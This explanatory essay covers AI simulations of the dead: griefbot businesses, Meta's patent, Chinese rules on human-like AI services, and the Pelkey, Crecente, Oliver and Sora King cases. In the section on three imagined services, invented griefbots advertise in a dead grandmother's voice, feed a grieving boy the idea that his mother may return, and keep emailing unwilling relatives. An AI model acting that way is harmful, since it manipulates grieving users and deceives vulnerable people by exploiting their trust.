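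Western firms sell mainly to mourners and to people preparing for their own deaths. Project December, the website that Joshua Barbeau used, has charged about ten dollars for a simulation built from a questionnaire. HereAfter AI interviews customers, whose relatives can later ask questions and hear the recorded answers. Its subscriptions started at around four dollars a month in the early 2020s. StoryFile does something similar with video. You, Only Virtual builds a chatbot from the messages two people exchanged, so that it imitates, for example, how a mother talked to one particular child. In November 2025 the start-up 2wai advertised an app that makes a talking avatar from a few minutes of phone footage. The advertisement, which appalled many viewers, showed a pregnant woman consulting an avatar of her dead mother, and then her son talking to it as he grew up.

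A mourner can get a rough griefbot free from a general chatbot. A specialist firm therefore has to offer a better likeness, as Super Brain does, or earn money from other sources, such as advertisers.

### Meta's patent

Social networks already hold the posts and messages of many dead people. On 30 December 2025 the US patent office granted Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, a patent on using a language model to simulate a social network user. Meta had applied in 2023 and listed its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, as the lead inventor. The patent describes training a model on someone's past activity, such as posts, comments, likes and messages, so that a bot can react to other people's posts and answer their messages as that person would. It also mentions simulated voice and video calls. The bot could stand in for a user who is taking a long break or who has died. The inventors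 argue that a user's absence makes the network worse for their followers, and that death makes the absence permanent.

A Meta spokesperson told Business Insider in February 2026 that the company had no plans to go ahead with this example. That is believable, since a patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention without obliging the owner to build it. Microsoft obtained a patent in 2020 on chatbots modelled on particular people, including dead ones, and one of its managers also said the company had no plans for such a product.

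Even so, the arrangement in Meta's patent differs from what the specialist firms sell in how people become interactants, which matters for consent. Zhang Xinyu went looking for a griefbot, but a woman whose dead friend's account began commenting on her holiday photographs would have become an interactant without doing anything.

### Three imagined services

In the scenarios mentioned earlier, the Cambridge researchers Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska gave each invented product a business model and described how pursuing it could harm someone. None of these harms requires a malicious company or a technical failure.

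In the case of MaNana, a griefbot service, a granddaughter builds a simulation of her grandmother from old messages and voice notes, without the grandmother ever having agreed to it. At first the griefbot comforts her. When her premium trial ends, it starts advertising in her grandmother's voice and style, and answers a question about carbonara by recommending a delivery firm. An ordinary banner advertisement beside the chat would annoy her, but this one uses her trust in her grandmother, who would never have told her to order the dish in. She comes to feel that she has let a company use her grandmother. She wants to end the arrangement respectfully, but the service offers no way to do so beyond deleting her account.

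The dying mother leaves her young son a griefbot from a service called Paren't. It helps him for a while, but it adapts its replies to what he seems to want, which is to have his mother back. It begins to talk as if she were still present and the two of them might soon meet. The mother consented, and the surviving parent presumably did too. The fault is in the design, which rewards replies the boy responds to, when he needs to be told that his mother has died and can't come back.

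The older man who secretly bought a twenty-year subscription from Stay was the donor, and he consented to everything. One of his children wants nothing to do with the griefbot but still gets a stream of emails. The other talks to it, finds the conversations exhausting, and then feels guilty about what will happen to the bot if she stops. Neither can have it suspended, because that would breach the contract their father signed.

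To prevent such outcomes, the researchers proposed that services get consent from both the data donor and the interactant, admit only adults, explain the system's risks and limits plainly, and provide a dignified way to retire a griefbot. Requiring consent from both people would have stopped Stay from sending its first email, and the age limit addresses the Paren't case.

MaNana is a harder case because the grandmother died without being asked for her consent. A strict requirement of donor consent would forbid nearly every griefbot that mourners use today, including most of those in the Fudan interviews, since few people have left instructions about it. For cases like hers, the researchers suggested instead that a service could ask the person uploading the data questions, such as whether they had ever talked with the grandmother about how she wanted to be remembered. Asking would cost a company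 almost nothing and might make some people stop. But it can't protect a grandmother whose granddaughter answers carelessly, and it doesn't address the advertising, which needs its own rule. A flat ban on selling anything through a simulated relative would be simple to state, and mourners would lose little except, perhaps, the free version.

The researchers suggested retiring griefbots with a closing ceremony, possibly a kind of digital funeral, whose form would depend on the user's culture. The harder practical questions are who may request retirement and what it ends. If the chemistry teacher's daughter finds the griefbot of her mother oppressive and her brother still talks to it every Sunday, simply keeping or retiring it will disappoint one of them. A company could settle most such disputes by stopping the bot from contacting the daughter while keeping it available to her brother. It could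 also end the conversations permanently but return the messages and voicemails to the family, so that the originals survive. The decision may fall to creditors if the company seeks bankruptcy protection, as StoryFile did in 2024.

### Dead people in China's Civil Code and data law

China has gone further than most countries in regulating services of this kind, and two of its general statutes covered the dead before it began. Under Article 994 of the Civil Code, in force since 2021, a dead person's spouse, children and parents may sue anyone who infringes the person's name, likeness, reputation, honour, privacy or remains. Siblings, grandparents and grandchildren may sue only if there is no spouse or child and both parents are dead. The article's list ends with "etc.", and the code elsewhere extends the protection of likeness to the voice, so a court could well apply the article to a voice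 clone.

Article 49 of the Personal Information Protection Law, also from 2021, lets close relatives consult, copy, correct and delete a dead person's data, unless that person arranged otherwise while alive. The relatives must be acting for their own lawful and legitimate interests.

The first of these provisions explains why firms such as Super Brain ask families for permission. In *“复活”逝者* (2024), a report on AI "resurrection" in the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao, legal experts warned that a provider without either the dead person's authorisation or the family's consent risks civil liability and, in serious cases, prosecution. They added that the provider must still protect the privacy of the data even when relatives make the request. When fans made an avatar of the singer Qiao Renliang, Article 994 entitled his parents to sue.

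However, the code gives the children a right to sue over misuse, which is not quite the same as a power to grant permission, and it does not state whether one child's agreement binds another. If the teacher's daughter commissions an avatar and her brother objects, he can still sue. If both agree, nobody is left to enforce the note their mother wrote on the first page of her diary forbidding it. Under Article 49, the mother's arrangements can limit what her children may do with her data, so her note has some effect, but the article appoints no one to enforce those arrangements if the children ignore them.

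### The measures on human-like AI

On 10 April 2026, five Chinese government departments adopted interim measures on "human-like interactive services", effective 15 July. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a law firm's Japanese translation of the full text, defines these as services that use AI to imitate a natural person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction to the public in China. A commercial griefbot closely fits this definition. Customer service, study aids and work assistants fall outside it if they involve no continuing emotional interaction. A general chatbot that a user asks to play her father for an evening is a less clear case.

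The measures deal with living users, and above all with their dependence on the service. Providers may not pander to users so much that they induce dependence and damage real relationships, emotionally manipulate them into unreasonable decisions, or make replacing social contact one of a service's aims. They must tell users that they are dealing with an AI system, repeat the reminder prominently when someone shows signs of dependence, and prompt anyone who has been talking for two hours to watch the time. The measures contain no provision on dead people and do not require the consent of the person a service imitates.

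Providers must make it easy for users to leave. When a user asks to stop, by pressing a button or typing a keyword, the provider must end the service promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep them. For example, a simulated grandmother may not plead with her granddaughter to stay.

If a provider breaks the measures and no other statute sets a penalty, the authorities can warn it and order it to correct the breach. Fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan follow only if it refuses or the case is serious, and rise to 200,000 yuan if the breach harms someone's life or health. At Super Brain's 2023 prices, five to ten basic avatars cost 100,000 yuan. An order to close the service would hurt a company far more than these fines.

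The measures had a large effect on the day they came into force, without any fines. According to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*, China's two largest AI platforms shut down their customised personas that day, ten days after announcing the shutdown. Millions of users had built relationships with such personas. Users lost personas they had made of dead relatives as well as fictional boyfriends.

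The Cambridge researchers had not imagined griefbots being retired on this scale, and the measures did little to make the process dignified. They require advance notice where possible but set no minimum period. They entitle users to copy their chat history, but not the persona that generated the replies. Ten days' notice is enough to export a file, but it is very short for someone who has talked to a simulated parent most evenings for a year. A longer notice period would have cost the platforms little.

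### The abandoned ban on simulating older people's relatives

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025), issued on 27 December, invited comments on a draft of the measures until 25 January 2026. Article 13 of the draft forbade providers to simulate the relatives of elderly users, or people in certain other relationships with them. The adopted text omits this ban but contains a similar one that protects minors.

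| | Draft of December 2025 | Measures in force since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated relatives for older users | Forbidden | No specific rule; providers must guide older users, warn them prominently of risks and answer their requests for help |
| Simulated relatives for minors | Allowed as emotional companionship, if a guardian expressly consents | Forbidden, even with a guardian's consent |
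| Training models on users' conversations | Needs the user's separate consent | Needs separate consent only where the conversations contain sensitive personal information |

The adopted measures do not explain the change. The best argument for the original ban is the case of the woman on the video call with a simulation of her dead son. Older people are more likely than others to have failing sight or dementia, so they may not notice or understand a reminder that they are talking to an AI system. Their families may want them deceived, in which case nobody who knows the truth will complain. A flat ban addresses these problems without requiring anyone to judge what a particular user understands. Fraud is another danger, and Chen (2026), in *构建良性治理生态，促进数字虚拟人技术发展应用*, raises it as a risk of virtual humans for older people in general. A thief could imitate a grandson to ask for money, but a ban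 on registered providers would not have stopped thieves, who already break the law.

A more general defence of the Chinese rules rests on how they differ from American ones. Xin (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compared the December draft with laws in New York and California. In her account, the American laws treat AI as a neutral tool, let adults decide what relationships to have with it, and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide. The Chinese approach treats users as vulnerable and tries to protect their ties with other people. On that view, it is a problem if a widow's children visit less because she has a simulated husband to talk to, even if she is content.

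One objection to the ban is that it would have denied simulations of relatives to older people, the group that has lost the most relatives. Chinese law on the rights of older people covers everyone from the age of 60. If regulators had used that threshold, Super Brain would have had to withdraw Zhang Xinyu's avatar of her father when she turned 60, thirteen years later. Turning 60 does not make an adult less able to decide whether to talk to an avatar. The ban would also have covered living relatives, so a father could not have used a simulation of a daughter working abroad, even with her help. It also fitted awkwardly with government policy, since the draft itself encouraged AI companionship for the elderly. Guo (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*, reports that the adopted measures encourage it too.

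Age is a crude test of vulnerability. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the adopted measures for using a single criterion to decide who needs special protection, and propose that regulators also consider a user's mental condition. This suits griefbots well, because a man of 35 whose wife died last week may be in more danger from a simulation of her than a healthy woman of 70 would be from a simulation of a husband who died ten years ago. The proposal would be hard to apply, though, because a company can learn a user's mental condition only by questioning or monitoring them, and it would then hold highly sensitive data.

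On balance, the regulator was right to drop the ban. Deception was the wrong that mattered in the Super Brain case, and the duty to tell users that they are talking to an AI system addresses it directly, at least for a continuing service. A single video call might not count as one. Enforcement is weaker, because the mother could not have reported a breach she did not know about. But the measures require providers to accept complaints from the public as well as from users, so a neighbour or cousin who disapproved could have reported it for her.

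### The draft on digital virtual humans

The Cyberspace Administration published a second set of rules, draft measures on "digital virtual humans", on 3 April 2026. They would close some of these gaps for avatars with a face. The draft defines a digital virtual human as a virtual image that simulates human appearance and has features such as a voice, behaviour or personality. This definition covers Super Brain's avatars but not griefbots that only exchange text, and it seems to exclude voice clones with no picture.

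Huang, a lawyer, sets out the draft's main duties in *数字虚拟人新规解读和对零售行业的主要影响及合规建议*, a guide for retailers. Anyone who uses sensitive personal information, such as a face or a voice, to model a person must fully inform that person and get their separate consent, meaning consent to this specific use rather than to general terms. Providers and the businesses that use their services must keep logs. The words "digital human" must stay visible in the display area whenever the figure is on screen. On a labelled video call, the old woman would have had those words beside her son's face throughout, though they would have helped only if she could read them and nobody had covered them.

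Huanqiu's *网信办拟出台新规 全流程规范数字虚拟人服务* (2026) reports that the draft also covers what happens after somebody withdraws consent. The data law already requires companies to delete personal information in that case. *Analysis of China's Draft Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026), by the lawyer Xiangxiang Ma, explains that a provider must suspend or end the service at once and cancel the virtual human's registration if it finds a serious risk. The fines match those in the measures on human-like AI.

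It is unclear how the draft applies to dead people. Huang, Huanqiu and Ma describe the rights it protects, but none mentions a provision on the dead or their relatives. The consent they describe comes from the natural person whom the virtual human depicts, who can also withdraw it. Zhang Xinyu's dead father can do neither. A strict reading would forbid an avatar of anyone who had not agreed to one before dying, which would end most of Super Brain's business. Its founder told AFP that he saw regulation as inevitable and positive, which suggests that he expects the family's consent to be enough. A looser reading would leave the matter to the Civil Code, and so to the dead person's spouse, children and parents. The regulator could settle this with one sentence in the final version stating whose consent counts after a death and what happens when relatives disagree.

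That version had not appeared by late summer 2026. Consultation closed on 6 May, and an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of such rules, *Cybersecurity regulation in Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026), lists the responses as still being processed. In August, Chen, a law professor at Nankai University, urged the government to bring the measures into effect soon.

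### The three services under Chinese rules

Chinese law is clearest about Paren't. A company may not offer a virtual relative to a minor, so it could not sell the dying mother her griefbot, even if she and the boy's father both wanted it. The draft on virtual humans repeats this ban. The ban goes as far as the Cambridge researchers' proposal to admit only adults, and it would cover a boy of seventeen as well as the grandson in 2wai's advertisement. The mother could still record messages for her son to watch on his birthdays, because a recording does not imitate her in a continuing conversation. He would hear her real words, without any promise of a visit. The rule binds companies that serve the public, so it probably would not apply to a father who set up a simulation on his own computer.

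The rules would be harder to enforce against MaNana. The measures in force prohibit emotional manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions against their interests, but ordering carbonara on a dead grandmother's advice is not obviously unreasonable. The prohibition might apply only if the bot recommended something like a loan. The company would need the granddaughter's consent to share her conversations with the delivery service, but it could show her the advertisement without sharing them. The draft on virtual humans would prohibit false promotion and improper inducement to buy, according to a summary on Mondaq, but it would cover the bot only if the simulated grandmother had a face. China's advertising law requires advertisements to be recognisable as such, and the company could comply by adding the word "advertisement" without changing the grandmother's voice.

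A lawsuit under the Civil Code is another option, since the company is using the dead woman's voice to sell things. But the granddaughter could not sue while her grandmother's husband or any of her grandmother's children were alive. Her mother or father would have to do it. She could still ask the company herself to delete her grandmother's data, because the data law counts a grandchild as a close relative.

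The rules restrict Stay in some ways but not others. The daughter who talks to the simulation can end any conversation at once, and the company may not use guilt to keep her. But leaving a conversation does not cancel the subscription, and the measures do not address a contract signed by a third person who has since died. Her brother, who never opened the app, may not count as a user. His best argument is that the company needs a lawful basis to use his email address. His father's signature does not obviously provide one, so he can probably make the emails stop.

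The children may find it harder to get the simulation itself deleted. Article 49 lets them ask the company to delete their father's data, unless he arranged otherwise while alive. A twenty-year griefbot contract looks very much like such an arrangement. If it counts as one, a provision that protects the dead from their relatives would keep a simulation running that none of those relatives want. A court could avoid this by reading the exception to cover what their father wanted done with his data, but not what he wanted his children to put up with. The company would then keep the griefbot until the subscription ended, but would have no one to send it to.

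## Homicide victims simulated with and without their families' consent

Super Brain's founder seems to think a family's permission is enough to justify an avatar. Zhang Xinyu's avatar of her father talks mainly to her, so few other people have a reason to object. In 2024 and 2025, AI versions of three American homicide victims addressed people outside their families: a judge, the users of a chatbot platform and the audience of an online interview. Relatives made two of these simulations. The third family learned of the simulation only when the victim's father came across it.

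### The Pelkey hearing

On 13 November 2021, Christopher Pelkey, a 37-year-old army veteran, got out of his truck at a red light in Chandler, Arizona, and walked towards a car whose driver, Gabriel Horcasitas, had been honking at him. Horcasitas shot him dead. A first jury found Horcasitas guilty, but a court vacated the verdicts because prosecutors had withheld text messages from Pelkey's phone. In March 2025 a second jury rejected Horcasitas's claim of self-defence and convicted him of manslaughter.

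Before an American judge sentences someone for a killing, the victim's relatives may describe their loss in a victim impact statement. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, had been thinking about hers for two years. OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot* (2025) reports that she could not find her own words but kept hearing what her brother would say, so she decided to have a simulation of him deliver the statement. She wrote the script herself. PetaPixel's *Slain Man's AI-Generated Avatar* (2025) credits the video to her, her husband Tim and Scott Yentzer. They used family photographs and a YouTube video to imitate Pelkey's face and voice. The simulated likeness was not a griefbot, because it recited a fixed text and could not answer anyone.

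The hearing took place on 1 May 2025. *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements* (Martinson, 2025) counts nearly 50 written statements and ten spoken ones. Pelkey's brother read aloud something Pelkey had written. The family played the AI video last. The figure on screen began by introducing itself as a "version" of Pelkey "recreated through AI" from his picture and voice profile. The video included some real footage of him, and the figure told the court that it was "a true representation" of who he had been. It told Horcasitas that in another life they "probably could have been friends", and added, "I believe in forgiveness and in God who forgives."

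Judge Todd Lang responded, "I loved that AI." He called the message genuine and thought Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness" matched the character others had described that day. He also noted that the family had demanded the maximum sentence, but that he hadn't heard Pelkey ask for it.

Lang then sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years for manslaughter, the most he could give because prosecutors had alleged no aggravating factors. The defence had asked for seven years. Accounts of the prosecution's request differ. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) reports a request for nine years, while ABA Journal's *Likeness of man killed in road-rage incident gives impact statement at sentencing* reports that Lang exceeded the request by one year, which would make it nine and a half.

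### The appeal

Horcasitas's lawyer, Jason Lamm, filed a notice of appeal the same day. According to Michigan Public (2025), he accepted that victims have an "unfettered right" to give their views at sentencing, and questioned only how much the judge had relied on the video. But Lamm had not objected when the family played it, so the appeal judges could step in only for what Arizona law calls fundamental error, a mistake serious enough to make the proceeding unfair.

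Horcasitas argued that a lifelike recreation gave invented statements undeserved authority. The state replied that the video was reliable because Wales had been close to her brother, believed he would have said these things, and had written nothing that contradicted the statement another brother read. The state and the family, who filed their own brief, also argued that the video was clearly credited to Wales and was no different from other videos families show at sentencing, as Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026) reports.

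On 30 September 2026, three judges of the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence. They compared the video with photographs from an earlier case, *State v. Rose*, which showed a murdered police officer's children at his grave. The photographs were nearly unfairly prejudicial, but they recorded a real moment. The panel wrote that the AI video showed Pelkey's thoughts as "created from the imaginings of the victim's sister", and that it "erases the interpretive distance" between what a family believes and what the victim thought. The panel also wrote that "No disclaimer could cure that error", since the figure had called itself a true representation.

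The ruling is narrower than some headlines suggested. In a summary titled *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair*, the technology lawyer Brown (2026) notes that the panel found nothing wrong with the genuine footage. The decision does not stop relatives from telling a judge what they think the victim would have said. Wales plans to do this at the new hearing. She told Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, that she is prepared to read the same script herself. Lang is due to preside again, but as of early October the hearing had no date.

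Courts elsewhere have little other guidance. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported soon after the hearing that a federal judicial panel had proposed a rule on AI-generated evidence at trials. Such a rule would not have covered the Pelkey video, because the video was shown at a sentencing hearing, not a trial, and Arizona's courts have their own rules of evidence.

### The case for the video

Relatives already speak for murdered people in American courtrooms, and they often tell the judge what the victim would have wanted. Wales could lawfully have read her whole script aloud. According to The Copper Courier, the family's lawyer, Jessica Gattuso, said Arizona lets victims give their statements in any digital format. The video included a statement that it was made with AI, no jury saw it, and the family produced it only after the verdict. Judges often have to disregard things they have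 seen or heard. Lang also seems to have understood that the words were the family's, since he told them they had let Pelkey speak from his heart "as you saw it".

Wales gave her own defence on 27 October 2026, four weeks after the ruling, at a public panel at Harvard. O'Grady (2026), in *'Digital resurrection' leaves legal, moral questions to the living*, reports that she had feared the judge would know her brother only from autopsy photographs and footage of the shooting. She wanted Lang to see a person. She openly wanted the maximum sentence, which she thought her brother "was owed". But she tried to keep her own anger and bitterness out of the script and include only what she was sure he would say, so the figure did not ask for a particular sentence.

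This restraint deserves some credit, because a family that only wanted to use a dead man's face to punish his killer would have written something much harsher. Wales also has a point when she compares the ruling with the early treatment of photography, since unfamiliar evidence can look more dangerous than it is. She told Gault that American courts took about 15 years to accept photography.

### The case against it

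When a sister tells a judge, "Chris would have forgiven you," the judge hears her opinion and can consider how well she knew her brother and how grief might have affected her view. The video presented the same opinion to Lang as if it came from Chris instead of her. Its opening disclosure explained how the family had made the pictures and sound, but Lang also needed to know how much of the content was guesswork. Horcasitas had no way to challenge the statement, since Chris had never made it.

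The response to the script's statement about forgiveness shows that this danger is real. At Harvard, Wales said she didn't have the figure forgive Horcasitas because she didn't know whether her brother would have done so. She had written only that he believed in forgiveness. Lang heard "obvious forgiveness", as did many of the journalists who covered the hearing. In 2025 CBS News reported that the words came to Wales once she thought about what her brother would say, "knowing he would have forgiven him". Perhaps her view changed over the following year, or perhaps she had always distinguished between believing in forgiveness and forgiving this particular man. Either way, the judge credited Pelkey with forgiveness that Wales says she deliberately left out of the script. If Wales had read the lines herself, the judge could have asked her what she meant.

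On the panel, Kathleen Coleman, a Harvard classicist who teaches a course on loss, raised a more general objection with Wales. She said that scripting another person's words, however sure the writer is, risks denying "the reality of human engagement", because "Nobody is ever completely predictable." Her point applies even to a loving and careful script, since Pelkey might have surprised his sister. The other panellist, the legal scholar Leah Plunkett, sympathised with mourners who want more than an old recording, but said that they get little consistent legal guidance on how they may use a dead person's images and data.

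The video's effect on the sentence is harder to establish. A message of forgiveness would normally be a reason for leniency, yet Lang imposed the longest term he could. The appeal judges said that the video had played a role but that they could not tell exactly how it had affected him. One plausible explanation is that the forgiving words made Pelkey seem more admirable and his death a greater loss, which helped to lengthen the sentence. Wales told Gault that she had meant to sway the judge. But Lang might have chosen ten and a half years without the video, since he had also heard from ten relatives and friends and had dozens of letters. Wales says that he mentioned the video only once in about half an hour, although he refers to it several times in the appeal judges' extract from his remarks.

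The new hearing won't show whether the video affected the original sentence. If Lang imposes the same sentence after Wales reads the script, the video may have made no difference, or he may still remember it.

On balance the appeal judges were right. Banning the synthetic part restricted the family very little, because they could still use photographs, real recordings, Pelkey's own writing and the whole script, read by his sister. Allowing the synthetic part exposed a defendant to extra years in prison based partly on sentences that nobody could attribute to the victim. A ban on only misleading videos would be hard to apply, because judges would have to watch a video before deciding whether it had misled them.

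### Jennifer Crecente on Character.AI

Jennifer Crecente was an 18-year-old high-school student in Texas when her former boyfriend murdered her in 2006. Her father, Drew Crecente, went on to run a charity in her name to prevent violence in teenage relationships. In October 2024 an automatic search alert led him to a profile on Character.AI, a platform where users create and share chatbots with custom personalities. The profile had his daughter's full name and yearbook photograph.

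An unidentified user created the chatbot of Jennifer Crecente, a murdered girl, without asking her family. Its profile presented her as a friendly expert on video games, technology and popular culture. Jennifer had never worked as a journalist, but her uncle, Brian Crecente, is a well-known writer on video games, and the creator or the software may have confused the two. The page's counter showed at least 69 chats.

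Drew Crecente asked Character.AI to take the chatbot down, and his brother complained publicly on X. The company replied there that it was removing the chatbot for breaking its rules on impersonation. Its terms already forbade users to impersonate any person, but it had no effective way of finding breaches, so enforcement depended on Crecente having set up an alert for his daughter's name.

Later the same month, journalists found more chatbots on the platform that imitated dead teenagers: Brianna Ghey, a British girl murdered at 16, and Molly Russell, who took her own life at 14. The company deleted those too once it was told about them, and it has kept its ban on impersonation. Its largest rule change since then came in November 2025, when it stopped people under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. That may protect teenagers who use the platform, but it doesn't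 prevent adults from creating chatbots that imitate dead teenagers.

Character.AI also displayed a warning that everything its characters said was made up. The warning was accurate, but it would have been little comfort to Drew Crecente, who knew his daughter was dead. He objected to a stranger and a company using her name and face for other people's amusement, and he had to deal with her death again to stop them.

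### The interview with Joaquin Oliver

Joaquin Oliver was 17 when a gunman killed him and 16 other people at his school in Parkland, Florida, on 14 February 2018. His parents, Manuel and Patricia Oliver, became campaigners for stricter gun laws and have used his likeness in that work for years. A 2020 video showed a simulated Joaquin asking people to vote in that year's election. In 2024 the campaign sent members of Congress phone messages in a clone of his voice. People wrote the words for both.

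The version released in August 2025 could hold a conversation. The parents invited Jim Acosta, a former CNN presenter, to be the first journalist to interview it, and he published the interview on his online show on what would have been Joaquin's 25th birthday. Acosta asked the avatar what had happened to him, and it replied that he had been taken from this world too soon by gun violence. When Acosta asked for a solution, it recommended stronger gun laws, mental health support and community engagement. The conversation also covered other subjects, including *Star Wars*.

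Many viewers found the interview ghoulish. Some pointed out that Acosta could have spoken to students who survived the shooting. Manuel Oliver answered that he and his wife had come up with the idea, and that people troubled by the AI were missing the real problem, which was that someone had shot his son.

His reply is a good answer to the charge that Acosta exploited the family, but it does not address the worry that the avatar's opinions were not Joaquin's. Joaquin's parents say that he wrote in favour of background checks for gun buyers as a schoolboy, so the general position was probably close to his own. But a language model would give a similar three-part recommendation to anyone who asked about gun violence, and viewers could not recognise anything in it as the view of one particular 17-year-old. His writings also could not reveal what he thought about his own murder.

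Still, the interview was political speech, and the Olivers could have argued for the same laws in their own names. Viewers knew from the start that they were watching an AI version and were free to ignore it, and no defendant's sentence depended on it. A government ban on such videos would restrict what grieving parents may say about a public issue, which is far more serious than keeping one out of a courtroom. The better criticism is that the format weakened the parents' case, because viewers argued about the avatar and paid less attention to guns.

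### What a family's consent can justify

| | Pelkey | Crecente | Oliver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorised it | His sister | Nobody; an anonymous user made it | Both parents |
| Who chose the words | His sister | A language model | A language model |
| Disclosure | Stated at the start, alongside a claim to be a "true representation" | A general warning that characters' statements are made up | Acosta presented it as an AI version |
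| Audience | A judge about to pass sentence | Users of the platform | The public |
| Evidence of the person's views | His writing, his faith and his relatives' memories | None | His support for background checks |
| Evidence that the person wanted an AI version | None known | None known | None known |

None of the three victims had given permission to be simulated. Pelkey and Crecente died before most people had heard of such simulations, and Oliver died in 2018. A strict rule requiring the person's own permission would have forbidden all three simulations. A family's consent is the usual substitute, and in some respects it is a good one.

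Requiring consent protects relatives. It would have spared Drew Crecente the shock of finding a chatbot of his daughter on a stranger's profile, and it gives parents like the Olivers control over how their child is presented to the public. Relatives also usually know best what the dead person would have hated. A platform should therefore not host a chatbot of a private person who has recently died unless the family agrees. Historians and journalists would lose almost nothing, because they can write about murder victims without simulating them.

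But relatives can consent to the use of a victim's face without knowing what the victim would have said. Doctors often ask relatives what an unconscious patient would choose. In 2006 David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies that had tested such predictions against the patients' own answers, and found that the relatives were right about 68 percent of the time. Those were mostly close relatives answering questions about treatment, and it is surely no easier to predict whether a man would forgive the stranger who shot him. The account that Crecente's chatbot gave of her career would have been just as false if her family had approved it.

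Relatives also cannot consent on behalf of someone outside the family whom the simulation could harm. Wales's authority over her brother's photographs did not let her waive Horcasitas's right to a fair sentencing. A family should need much better evidence of what the dead person thought for a simulation that could lengthen a prison sentence than for one that comforts a daughter at home. Most simulations, including the Oliver interview, fall somewhere between these two cases.

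In homicide cases, it can also be hard to decide who counts as the family, because many victims are killed by a husband, wife or parent. A rule that gave control to the closest relative would sometimes give a killer control of the victim's likeness, and the killer could use it to make her say that her death was an accident. Most American states already stop killers from inheriting from their victims, and any rule on likenesses would need a similar exception. It would also have to deal with ordinary disagreements between relatives. If Pelkey's brother had thought the script was wrong, the judge could not have learned that from the video.

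The dead person's own permission would remove some of these problems. Michigan Public reports that Wales has recorded her voice for her family, which gives them material for a voice clone and some evidence that she would not mind one. But even if Pelkey had signed a form agreeing to an AI version of himself, his sister would still have written the video's sentences about forgiveness. The family could have played a message about forgiveness if he had recorded one while he was alive, and the judge would have known the words were his.

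## Videos of Martin Luther King Jr. on OpenAI's Sora

Christopher Pelkey's family needed photographs, old footage and some technical skill to simulate him. On 30 September 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released Sora, an app that used a new model, Sora 2, to turn a typed description into a realistic ten-second video with sound. At first, only invited users in the United States and Canada could join. The Guardian's *Legacies Condensed to AI Slop* (2025) reports a million downloads in five days. Many users made videos of famous dead people, including the civil rights leader Martin Luther King Jr., who died in 1968.

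### Consent for the living only

Living people had to opt in to appear in Sora videos. Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* describes how new users filmed themselves from several angles, recorded some speech, and chose whether others could use the resulting likeness, called a cameo, in videos. In the *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the safety document for the launch, OpenAI promised not to generate public figures from text and to block videos of real people other than users who had consented.

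Read literally, that promise covered King. But when PCMag asked about dead celebrities, OpenAI replied, "we do allow the generation of historical figures", as quoted in Slashdot's *Sora's Controls Don't Block All Deepfakes or Copyright Infringements*. As far as the Guardian could tell, a historical figure was anyone famous and dead. OpenAI did not mention this exception in the system card or in its public safety statement of the same day, *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025).

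American law may explain why OpenAI treated the dead differently from the living. Libel law protects only the living, and the right to control commercial use of a person's name, voice or image, called the right of publicity, survives death in only some states. Ashkhen Kazaryan, a free-speech lawyer, told the Guardian that allowing videos of the dead was OpenAI's way of "dipping their toe in the water". The Public's Radio reported that Kristelia García, a law professor at Georgetown, saw little legal risk for a company in doing nothing "unless and until someone complains".

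OpenAI's consent rule for living people also failed at first. The actor Bryan Cranston appeared in videos without his consent, and OpenAI responded by strengthening its controls, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025). Unlike the videos of Cranston, the King videos broke no OpenAI rule about consent, because the company had none for the dead.

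### The videos and the daughters' objections

Some of the videos were silly, such as one of Queen Elizabeth II praising cheese puffs. Others were cruel. Users depicted King stealing from a shop, fleeing the police and acting out racist stereotypes, in one case during an imitation of his "I Have a Dream" speech. They also depicted the basketball player Kobe Bryant re-enacting the helicopter crash that killed him and his daughter.

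On 7 October Zelda Williams, the daughter of the actor Robin Williams, asked people to stop sending her AI videos of him. Axios' *OpenAI's Sora deepfakes of Robin Williams, George Carlin spark outrage* (2025) quotes her plea to "stop doing this to him and to me", which treats her father as a victim too. She also wrote that it was "NOT what he'd want". She had unusually good evidence for this, because before he died in 2014 he had arranged to stop anyone from using his likeness in advertisements or inserting him digitally into films until 2039. Those terms may not cover a ten-second joke video made by a stranger, but they show that he had thought about digital imitation and mostly did not want it.

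Bernice King, King's youngest daughter, replied the same day that she felt the same about her father, and added, "Please stop." She later wrote that many of the videos "never rose to the level of free speech" and were "foolishness" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*). This is doubtful as a statement of American law, since courts protect much foolish and even cruel speech about public figures. But she was asking a company to stop making the videos, and a company can refuse to make them even if the law protects them.

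### The joint statement

Late on 16 October, OpenAI and King's estate announced that the company had paused all videos of King while it "strengthens guardrails for historical figures". The pause covered respectful videos as well as the "disrespectful depictions" that had prompted it. OpenAI acknowledged "strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures", but said that public figures and their families "should ultimately have control" over how others use their likeness. Authorised representatives or estate owners could therefore ask OpenAI to keep a person out of Sora's cameos.

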